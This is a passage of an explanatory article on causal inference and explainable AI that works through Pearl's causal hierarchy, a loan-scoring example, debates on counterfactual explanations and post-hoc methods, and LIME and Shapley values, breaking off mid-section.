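# Causal theory and explainable AI: can explanations of black-box models support human causal understanding?

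## Background: black-box models, explanations added afterwards, and causal diagrams

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to explain why an AI model produced a given output. Causal theory, which draws on statistics, philosophy and computer science, studies how changing one quantity affects another. The two fields meet when someone reads an explanation of a model and forms a belief about causes, for example that a low income led to the refusal of a loan, or that larger savings would have made the borrower better able to repay. Most AI models learn from records of which things occurred together, so such beliefs may be wrong. Telling which are correct takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

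### Black-box models and post-hoc explanations

A black-box model gives a user an output for any input, but its workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Its input variables, such as income or age, are called features. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, attributes the difficulty of reading such models largely to high complexity and to non-linear relationships, in which an extra pound of income does not always change the output by the same amount. Gradient boosting, a typical example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. An analyst can print every tree and still not see why one applicant scored lower than another.

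Financial firms routinely use such models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it, which the Bank attributed largely to models from outside suppliers.

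One response to black-box models is to use a model simple enough to read instead. The other is to add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), this approach is attractive because developers can keep a high-performing black box and still recover some account of its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that most research has taken the post-hoc approach because black-box models often outperform readable ones, although researchers still disagree about how much accuracy a readable model gives up.

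Two kinds of post-hoc explanation are the commonest:

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction: "Of the 40 points by which this applicant fell below the average score, income accounts for 25 and savings for 15."
- A counterfactual explanation states which different inputs would have led the model to a different output, usually with the smallest change that is enough: "The model would have approved this loan had the stated income been £4,000 higher."

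In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms already using AI applied an explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which gives a general ranking of the features, and Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) (64%), a form of feature attribution.

Both example sentences describe a model, but readers can easily mistake them for statements about borrowers. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that explainable AI is fundamentally causal, and uses separate symbols for the predictive model and for the causal model of the world that produced the data. Effects can be separated in the same way. The effect on the prediction is how the model's output changes when somebody changes an input, and the effect in the world is how the real outcome changes when somebody changes the real quantity. For example, a clerk who types a higher income into a form changes only the prediction, whereas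 a pay rise may change how much the borrower can repay.

### Structural causal models and causal diagrams

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a mathematical theory of causation in the 1990s, partly from an idea that the geneticist Sewall Wright had put forward in the 1920s. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, presents the idea with a disease and one of its symptoms. Let x be the severity of the disease and y the severity of the symptom, and write

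y = βx + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Ordinary algebra lets anyone rearrange this into x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom brought on the disease. Wright's remedy was to add a drawing, with an arrow from the disease to the symptom. The equation then works like an assignment in a computer program: the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and never the reverse.

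A structural causal model is a set of such equations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each variable the model accounts for, which computes that variable's value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All chance enters through the background variables, so they are also called chance terms or noise. Once their values are set, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. The causal diagram is the picture of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

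Here is a small model of people who apply for a loan:

- income: I = U_I
- savings: S = 0.5I + U_S
- repayment capacity, or how much debt the person can really carry: Y = I + S + U_Y
- credit limit at another bank: L = Y + U_L

Each variable is measured relative to the average applicant, so I = −1 means an income one unit below average. The four U's are chance terms, independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The other bank sets its limit after imperfectly assessing repayment capacity, so L is an effect of Y. The diagram has four arrows: I → S, I → Y, S → Y and Y → L.

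Drawing an arrow is a weak claim, since the influence may be close to zero. Pearl points out that the stronger claims lie in the arrows an analyst leaves out. Leaving out an arrow from I to L in this diagram, for instance, amounts to claiming that the other bank responds to income only through its assessment of repayment capacity. Treating the chance terms as independent is also a claim, because it rules out any unrecorded factor, such as a wealthy family, that raises both savings and repayment capacity.

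### Seeing a value and setting it

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together, because hot weather increases both. Someone who sees high sales can therefore expect more crime, and yet closing every ice cream shop would do nothing for public safety. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook, use this case to separate two expressions that look alike:

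- P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happens to have the value x.
- P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y if somebody set X to x for everyone.

The second expression describes an intervention. To compute it, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this means erasing all arrows that point into X. If an intervention holds ice cream sales low, the arrow from temperature to sales disappears, and no connection between sales and crime remains. The procedure assumes that the intervention has no side effects. Pearl and colleagues give the example of forcing a patient to take a drug despite religious objections, which could affect recovery differently from taking it willingly. An analyst who suspects such a side effect has to include it in the model.

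The loan model gives a numerical example of the difference. Suppose a lender picks out applicants whose savings are one unit above average. Their expected income is 0.4 units above average (the covariance of I and S, 0.5, divided by the variance of S, 1.25), so their expected repayment capacity is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Suppose instead that a benefactor brings every applicant's savings to one unit above the original average. This does not affect incomes, which still average 0, so expected repayment capacity is 1. The extra 0.4 in the first case comes from higher incomes, which handing out savings does not produce.

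### Hidden common causes and back-door adjustment

Income in the loan model, like temperature in the ice cream case, is a common cause, or confounder. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel prizes per head. They relate it to a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. For chocolate and prizes, the third variable is plausibly economic prosperity. It is hidden because the data cover only chocolate and prizes, so an analyst has to think of it.

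If the common cause is on record, the analyst can correct for it. The standard illustration is a table of 700 patients who chose whether to take a new drug, which Pearl and colleagues work through:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

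The drug looks helpful for men and for women, but harmful overall. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson. In the story behind the table, oestrogen slows recovery with or without the drug, and women are much more likely than men to take it. Women make up 75% of those who took the drug and 23% of those who didn't, so the bottom row compares a mostly female group with a mostly male one.

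The back-door adjustment formula removes the imbalance:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here X is the drug, Y is recovery and Z is sex. The formula averages the recovery rates for men and women, weighted by their shares of the whole population (51% and 49%). If everyone took the drug, the expected recovery rate would be 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or about 83%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49, or about 78%. By coincidence, these are nearly the figures in the bottom row, but reversed. In the loan model, the same formula averages I + 1 over all incomes and gives 1, the effect of the benefactor's gift.

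The textbook's second story shows that comparing like with like can give the wrong answer. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the drug and no-drug columns swap places, and the rows now stand for low and high blood pressure at the end of the trial. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure and also has a toxic side effect. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure hides the benefit and leaves only the toxicity, so the right figures are the ones in the bottom row. A reader can't distinguish the two stories from the counts, because they differ in the direction of one arrow, which runs from sex to drug-taking in the first diagram and from drug-taking to blood pressure in the second.

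The back-door criterion turns this into a rule. A set of variables Z is suitable for adjustment if it contains no direct or indirect effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and holding the common effect fixed opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us that the second was tails. Pearl therefore advises great caution about the habit of adjusting for as many measurements as possible.

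Adjustment can succeed even when a common cause is unmeasured. In one of the textbook's diagrams, socioeconomic status affects who takes a drug, and it affects recovery only through body weight. Nobody recorded status, but adjusting for weight blocks the path. The problem is harder if, as the tobacco industry once argued, some gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If the records show only who smoked and who fell ill, no adjustment can separate the gene's effect from that of smoking, however many people the records cover. Measuring a step between smoking and cancer, such as tar deposits in the lungs, can sometimes make it possible to calculate smoking's effect without data on the gene.

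Somebody has to supply the diagram that all these calculations depend on. In Pearl's account, every causal conclusion from observational data rests on at least one causal assumption that those data cannot test. A larger sample tends to make a doubtful statistical assumption matter less, but it does not reduce the error caused by a wrong arrow in the diagram.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

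In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one.

| Level | Activity | General question | Question about loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | What does X tell me about Y? | Do people with larger savings have more capacity to repay? |
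| 2. Intervention | Doing | What happens to Y if I set X? | Would a scheme that tops up savings increase capacity to repay? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | What would Y have been, had X been different? | Could this borrower have repaid, had their income been average? |

The expressions from the ice cream case belong to the first two levels. A counterfactual needs new notation. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes questions about interventions, which are typically about the future, from counterfactual questions, which are about something that has already happened.

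Two examples show why data from a lower level cannot answer every question at a higher one. Suppose a disease and a symptom have a correlation of 0.6. If both follow a bell curve, a model in which the disease causes the symptom fits the records exactly as well as one in which the symptom causes the disease, but only in the second would suppressing the symptom cure anyone. An experiment would show which model is right. For the step from intervention to counterfactual, Pearl imagines a drug trial in which equal shares of patients die with and without treatment. The drug may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved just as many others. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment, so nobody can tell whether the drug killed a particular patient. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural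 causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels unanswered.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict an outcome from labelled past examples, at the first level in its table, the level of association. Pearl argues that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays at this level, whatever the property is, so a better fit does not move it up.

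A complete structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels. For a counterfactual about one individual, the calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the individual's chance terms from what actually happened.
2. Change the variable in question, by replacing its equation with the new value.
3. Recompute the outcome from the altered equations, keeping the chance terms from step 1.

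Pearl and colleagues work this out for a student called Joe. X is time in an after-school programme, H is homework and Y is the exam score, all in standard deviations from the mean. The equations are H = 0.5X + U_H and Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, and we want to know what he would have scored with twice the homework. Step 1 gives U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75, which stands for whatever else about Joe helps him in exams. Step 2 sets H = 2. Step 3 gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Setting H = 2 for all students, written do(H = 2), gives an expected score of only 0.8. Joe's score is higher because the calculation keeps his own values of X and U_Y, which are both above average.

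The record often doesn't contain enough information to determine the chance terms exactly. In that case, step 1 gives a probability distribution over them, and step 3 gives an expected value or a range of likely values.

### A credit score and one applicant

A lender deciding on a loan cannot observe the applicant's repayment capacity, Y. It knows the applicant's income, savings and credit limit at another bank, and it has records of past borrowers whose repayment capacity later became clear. It uses these records to fit a score, f, that predicts Y from income, savings and credit limit.

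The best score follows from the equations. Income and savings together give the estimate I + S, which misses Y by the chance term U_Y and so has an error variance of 1. The credit limit L is a separate measurement of Y, which misses by U_L and also has an error variance of 1. The two errors are independent. If the lender puts weight w on I + S and weight 1 − w on L, the error variance of the combination is w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.5. The score is therefore the plain average of the two estimates:

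f = 0.5I + 0.5S + 0.5L

Its error variance is 0.5, half that of either estimate alone. If the chance terms follow a bell curve, no other formula for predicting Y from these three features has a smaller expected squared error, and a black-box model trained on enough records would come close to this one. The weights are for prediction and may not match effects in the world. The formula is short enough to read, so anyone can test an explanation method by running it on the formula and comparing the result with a known answer.

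The lender grants loans at scores of −1 or above. One applicant's income and savings are each one unit below average (I = −1, S = −1), and their credit limit is two units below average (L = −2). Their score is −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2, so the lender refuses the loan.

Even this short record supports a counterfactual about the applicant's life, such as what their savings would have been with an average income. The savings equation gives U_S = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so this person saves somewhat less than others on the same income. Keeping that chance term and setting I = 0 gives savings of −0.5 instead of −1. Repayment capacity is less certain because nobody has observed it. Both estimates of it are −2, so the best guess for U_Y is 0, with a variance of 0.5. A counterfactual about the score alone doesn't require inferring a chance term, because the formula for f contains none. Anyone can enter different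 inputs into the lender's model and see what score it would have produced.

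## Deciding which causal question the explanation has to answer

An applicant whom a lender has refused is likely to ask why. The question can mean three different things, and the loan example gives a different answer to each:

- **The model question: how does this model work?** It adds up income, savings and the credit limit at the other bank, and halves the sum. The lender refuses anyone who scores below −1.
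- **The decision question: why did the lender refuse this applicant?** Their score was −2. With the same income and savings but an average credit limit, it would have been −1, which is enough for a loan.
- **The world question: what makes people able to repay?** Income and savings do. The credit limit does not, because the other bank sets it in response to repayment capacity.

The credit limit therefore belongs in the answers to the model and decision questions, but not in the answer to the world question. If the other bank raised this applicant's limit as a favour, the score would go up but the applicant would be no better able to repay.

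People can easily confuse these questions. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes an AI model that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis and an explanation tool that ranks low blood pressure as the leading factor. A doctor may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, although the tool has only identified an input that raised the risk score. In another of CHAI's examples, a model correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous, but it did so because of the eyeball in the image. "The eyeball" correctly answers the decision question but is clearly absurd as an answer to the world question. Low blood pressure is a plausible answer to both, so the doctor has no obvious sign of having confused them.

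Karimi suggests sorting requests by their target. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, a request for feature weights is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about the decision. But answering the last question requires more than the model, because someone who wants a different decision has to change something in their life, and that change can have other effects. Karimi points out that further education, for example, also affects a person's age and salary.

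### What experiments on the model can settle

Anyone with access to the lender's model can enter the applicant's income and savings, set the credit limit to 0 and read the score. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense. In the lender's records, credit limits vary with income and savings, but the tester sets the limit independently of both, so no hidden common cause can distort the result. The tester can also score the same applicant with and without the change, so even counterfactuals about an individual score are easy to check.

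The lender runs its fitted formula on a physical machine, so what a clerk types in affects what comes out. Some philosophers object that a fitted formula is a mathematical object and that numbers don't cause other numbers, but that objection doesn't apply to the machine running the formula.

In these experiments, testers usually have to settle for a sample of the possible inputs, because twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a million combinations. The experiments also don't show the steps between input and output. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of two short programs that compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One keeps a running product, while the other writes out the whole chain of multiplications before working it out. Both give the same results, so someone who needs to know the steps has to look inside the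 program, which an outside supplier may not allow.

The world question is harder because nobody can change an applicant's income and leave the rest of their life as it was. A lender could run a trial that tops up some customers' savings, but usually it has only records, and then it needs a defensible causal diagram. Running the model a million times with different credit limits would show that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit, but not whether a higher limit helps anyone repay. The model's accuracy does not answer the question either, since the credit limit improves the lender's predictions because it is an effect of repayment capacity.

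### Causal understanding and the person who has it

The philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause applies to both models and the world. As Baron (2023) sets it out in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

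Whether a variable is a direct or indirect cause depends on which other variables the analyst includes. If an analyst considers only income and the credit limit, income is a direct cause of the limit, because raising income raises the limit. Once the analyst adds savings and repayment capacity and holds them fixed, changing income no longer affects the limit, so income is only an indirect cause.

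Woodward holds that an explanation needs both a cause and a generalisation that links the cause to its effect, so that a person can answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that the credit limit counted against them. The applicant knows a cause, but can't say whether a limit of −1 would have been enough. Someone who knows the formula can work out that the score would have been −1.5, which is still too low. Causal understanding in this sense is an ability, and a person can have more or less of it.

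Baron adds that the beliefs involved must be true. People can find an explanation satisfying because it is familiar or suggests a clear plan, and still be wrong about the causes. He also treats causal understanding as contrastive, meaning that an explanation must show why the model gave this output rather than a particular other one.

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist who works on medical AI, coined the word "causability" for the effect of an explanation on its reader. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition of causability as the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to a given level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a given setting. Unlike explainability, which is a property of the AI system, causability depends on the human.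 The same list of feature weights may therefore give a credit analyst the causal understanding it fails to give an applicant, and only a study of readers can establish whom it helps.

The definition doesn't specify whether the reader should understand the model or the world. It also includes satisfaction, which by Baron's argument can accompany a false belief. Chou and colleagues found one explanation framework whose developers had used a causability questionnaire with users even though the system wasn't based on a theory of causation. A good score on such a questionnaire doesn't show that users' causal beliefs were correct. Showing that requires a separate test of what they believe.

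### Whether counterfactual explanations identify causes

In 2021, Chou and colleagues doubted that counterfactual explanations give causal understanding, even though they look like direct answers to what-if questions. They reviewed more than twenty algorithms that produce such explanations for any model, and found only one that used structural causal models. They concluded that most of the others deliver spurious correlations, which can lead to wrong or biased explanations. In 2026, Karimi still complained of the field's "near-total disregard" for seeking out the causal model.

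However, a counterfactual explanation can be a causal answer to the decision question without any such theory behind it. If someone changes the credit limit from −2 to 0 in the lender's model and the refusal becomes an approval, the credit limit was a cause of the refusal by Woodward's definition. The correlation is spurious only if a reader takes the explanation to be about repayment capacity. Chou and colleagues' criticism is therefore sound for the world question but too broad for the decision question.

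Baron argues for the decision question in detail, using two standards. A method meets the basic standard if the information it gives is always causal, and the complete standard if it always gives all the causes. He argues that counterfactual explanations meet the basic standard. When several inputs have to change together, he treats the group as a single variable. Intervening on that variable changes the output, so the group is a cause and each input in it is part of a cause.

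This definition of a part seems too broad. Suppose the lender's form also asked for shoe size, which the formula ignores. Changing shoe size and income together could turn the refusal into an approval, so shoe size would count as part of a cause. An extra condition solves the problem by requiring the change to fail if any one member of the group keeps its actual value.

Counterfactual explanations do not meet the complete standard, because the usual methods look only for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In the loan example, raising any one of the three inputs by two units would have secured the loan, so income, savings and credit limit are all causes of the refusal. Many methods measure a change relative to how much the feature normally varies. Credit limits vary much more than incomes in this model (the standard deviations are about 2.3 and 1), so two units counts as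 a smaller change in credit limit than in income. Such a method would report only the credit limit, which is the only input with no effect on repayment capacity.

In Baron's example, a bank whose model uses race could choose a measure of distance that makes any change of race count as very large. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if it had decided the case. Methods that only suggest changes a person can make also leave out protected characteristics by design. But an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether those characteristics affected it.

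Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first contains every cause of the output, both single inputs and groups of inputs, with a guarantee that none is missing. It may be very long, so it could be a searchable database. The second contains a few counterfactual explanations chosen for their practical use. The complete list is hard to compute. With 20 features, there are over a million possible groups, each with many combinations of values to try, and Baron acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that computing the list is feasible.

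### Readable models, simplified explanations and outside evidence

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by not using black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation model can never be completely faithful. If it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell when.

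An explanation model can reach the same predictions as the black box from different features, so agreement between their outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts used to predict whether a person would be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

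The same thing can happen with the loan score. Suppose an analyst imitates the score using only income and savings. The best imitation is I + S, which accounts for 87% of the variation in the real score. It gives the refused applicant the correct score of −2, but it omits the credit limit, which contributed half of that total. The imitation is also a bad basis for advice, because it predicts that one more unit of income would raise the applicant's score to −1 and secure the loan. The real score would rise only to −1.5, and the lender would refuse again.

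Rudin recommends models that people can read, and disputes the claim that they are usually less accurate than black-box models when the features are meaningful. In 2018 she reported that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which used more than 130 factors. In her earlier work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved performance much more than changing the algorithm.

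Her case is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but it does not apply to a single statement that someone has checked by running the model. "With an average credit limit, the lender would have approved this loan" is exactly true, even though it describes only a small part of the model. A readable model also leaves the world question open. The lender's formula gives the credit limit the same weight as income, even though anyone can read it.

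Philosophers who defend post-hoc explanations reply differently to Rudin, arguing that science routinely relies on false simplifications. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. Under ordinary conditions their interactions barely affect the pressure, and leaving them out helps students see what does. By the same reasoning, an explanation model that sets minor influences to zero can help a reader understand a black box. It shows which features hardly matter in cases like the one being explained, and a simple explanation may be the only kind a person can follow.

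An approximate explanation can therefore give understanding, but whether it does depends on what it leaves out. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, but explanations of loan decisions rarely come with a similar account of when they fail. The imitation I + S misleads because it leaves out a feature that contributed half the score. A tester can discover this by using the explanation to predict the model's output for changed inputs and then running the model on them.

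Sullivan argues that people fail to understand a phenomenon through a model mainly because of "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She starts with a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of counters sit on a board and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. The rules are easy to understand, but at first the simulation explained only how segregation could arise. It began to explain segregation in actual cities years later, when researchers found some evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours influence where they move.

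Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low.
- **Future illness.** A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having a test reveals little about who will develop it. The network may thus partly track doctors' decisions, and its link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
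- **Sexual orientation.** A network guessed orientation from dating-site photographs, and with five pictures per person it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a standard measure of accuracy. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones, so link uncertainty is very high.

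Opacity is the same in all three cases, so Sullivan concludes that it can't explain why people learn more from some than from others. The comparison is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, evidence about the world concerns particular features, so it is useful only once someone has found out which features the model relies on. Sullivan accepts that people need this general knowledge of the model. Second, the evidence must match the question. The look of a mole is a good sign of cancer, but it is an effect of the disease, as the credit limit is an effect of repayment capacity. Understanding this link well helps people diagnose the cancer but doesn't help them prevent it.

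The debate continues. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) re-examines Sullivan's comparison of machine-learning models with simple scientific models. It treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without representing its underlying mechanism.

### Karimi's six questions and two theorems

Karimi's position paper of March 2026 goes furthest in tying explanation to causation. He reduces the many aims of explainable AI to six questions, and matches each pair to one of Pearl's levels:

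| Subject | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Q1: What explains the distribution of the data? Q2: What underlying factors generate it? | Association |
| Model | Q3: How does the model turn inputs into outputs? Q4: How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Decision | Q5: Why this decision for this input? Q6: Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

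He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. In his proofs, the AI model's inputs, inner workings and outputs are variables in this causal model, so the causal model has to describe the lender's software as well as the borrowers' finances.

The sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. It assumes that the causal diagram has no loops, that every common cause is measured and that the background variables are well defined. The proof takes the questions in turn, using the fact that the true model determines the distribution of the data, the result of any intervention and, through abduction, action and prediction, every counterfactual. The result is unsurprising given the definition of a complete answer.

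The necessity theorem states that a model which differs from the true one in any equation, or in the distribution of its background variables, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. Here Karimi needs a further assumption, that for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The theorem then follows in two steps:

1. If an analyst's model differs from the true one, the assumption guarantees a question on which they disagree.
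2. A complete answer is by definition the true model's answer, so the analyst's answer to that question is not complete.

The argument depends almost entirely on the definition and the assumption, so it matters whether the assumption is reasonable. Karimi supports the assumption with models that fit the same records but differ in the direction of an arrow. Intervening on one of the variables the arrow connects would give different results in each model, so we can tell the models apart by asking about interventions.

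Other pairs of models are harder to separate. In the loan example, repayment capacity is Y = I + S + U_Y, where U_Y has variance 1. Suppose another analyst writes Y = I + S + 2V, where V has variance 0.25. The equations and background variables differ, but the two models give the same results for every record, intervention and counterfactual that involves income, savings, repayment capacity and credit limit. Their answers can differ only if Q2 asks for the background variables and equations themselves. A complete answer would then include a copy of the true model, so it is unsurprising that the true model is necessary. The alternative is to treat such pairs as the same model, which weakens the theorem.

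The theorem also concerns all six questions together and does not show that each one requires the whole causal model. An analyst who wrongly believes that a higher credit limit makes people better able to repay can still calculate every score correctly and say exactly which inputs would have led to approval. Even a question about the world may require only part of the model. For example, an analyst can find the effect of savings on repayment capacity by adjusting for income and ignoring how the other bank sets its limits.

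Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are true by definition. He calls the true causal model an ideal to approximate, and compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor theoretically possible for a given problem. Researchers almost never have that predictor, but it defines what they are aiming for. He admits that he is replacing the problem of explaining an AI system with one at least as hard, finding the true causal model, but argues that researchers should face this problem openly instead of inventing more methods that nobody can properly evaluate.

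The comparison holds only in part. Researchers can test two classifiers on new data to see which comes closer to the ideal, but two causal models may fit new records of the same kind equally well. In that case, researchers need an experiment or outside knowledge to choose between them.

Karimi also concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies and nobody plans to intervene. How much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do. A lender checking whether its scores differ between men and women, for example, can start by comparing the scores, but it needs causal evidence to find out why they differ or what would close the gap.

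Karimi also discusses the objection that people don't reason in structural equations. They think about objects, forces and other people, and ask questions such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", which are hard to express as a change to one variable. He suggests adding more abstract layers to causal models to better match how people organise their knowledge, and accepts that critics may be right to look for different tools. The objection mainly concerns how to present an answer, because even an applicant who prefers a story to an equation needs the story to be right about what would have happened.

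### Matching the evidence to the question

Before choosing an explanation method, whoever has to supply the explanation can use the following table to check what evidence the request calls for.

| Question | Evidence needed | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Are there unusual patterns or differences between groups? | Records of inputs and predictions | A summary of correlations, labelled as such |
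| How does the model work? | Runs with inputs set across their range, and access to the inside if the steps matter | A readable model, or a simplified description that correctly forecasts new outputs |
| Why this decision? | Repeated runs of the same case, with inputs changed singly and in groups | A list of causes that is as complete as possible, with a few counterfactual explanations |
| What produces the outcome in the world? | A real-world experiment, or records together with a defensible causal diagram | A causal diagram with estimated effects |
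| What can this person do to get a different decision? | Runs of the model, plus evidence of how the person's actions would change the inputs | Recourse: recommended actions and their expected results |

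## Computing how much each input contributed to a prediction

The refused applicant's score is −2, and the average applicant's is 0. A feature attribution divides this gap among income, savings and credit limit. The lender's formula is a sum, so one way to divide the gap is to give each input its own term, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. Most black-box models are not simple sums, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Inputs also tend to be correlated, so it is unclear whether income should get credit for the savings that usually come with it. The main methods handle these interactions and correlations differently, and they can give quite different numbers for the same applicant.

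### LIME

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It imitates the black box, but only in the neighbourhood of one case:

1. Generate many inputs that differ slightly from the case.
2. Run the black box on each of them.
3. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features, and count the closest inputs most.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. For the loan score, they are about 0.5 for each feature, whichever applicant the analyst picks. Each weight is a rate of change, so one more unit of income adds about half a point to the score. The weight does not measure how much of the −2 comes from income. If the model being explained has curves or steps, the weights also depend on how far the analyst chooses to let the inputs in step 1 differ from the case.

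### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Suppose two movers earn £100 for shifting a piano that neither can shift alone. Whoever arrives second seems to contribute the whole £100, and whoever arrives first contributes nothing. Shapley's method averages each mover's contribution over every possible order of arrival, which gives them £50 each.

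In a model, the features take the place of the movers, and a feature "arrives" when its value becomes known. Let v(T) be the output to expect when only the features in the set T are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where n is the number of features, |T| is the number in T, and the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features in T. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

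This is the only way of dividing the total that has four properties:

- The values add up to the whole gap between this prediction and the average one.
- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal values.
- If two games are added together, each player's values add together too.

Shapley values became popular in AI after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the SHAP method and software in 2017. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. For ensembles of decision trees, such as gradient boosting, however, TreeSHAP calculates the exact values in a reasonable time, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

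### Filling in the features that are left out

The formula doesn't specify how to find v(T). The lender's model needs all three inputs, so an analyst who wants its output "when only income is known" has to put something in the other two boxes. There are two common ways to do it, both of which use a table of past applicants:

- **Conditional filling** keeps only the rows in which the known features have this applicant's values, and averages the model's output over those rows. In symbols, v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T].
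- **Marginal filling** keeps every row, overwrites the known features with this applicant's values, and averages the output. In symbols, v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

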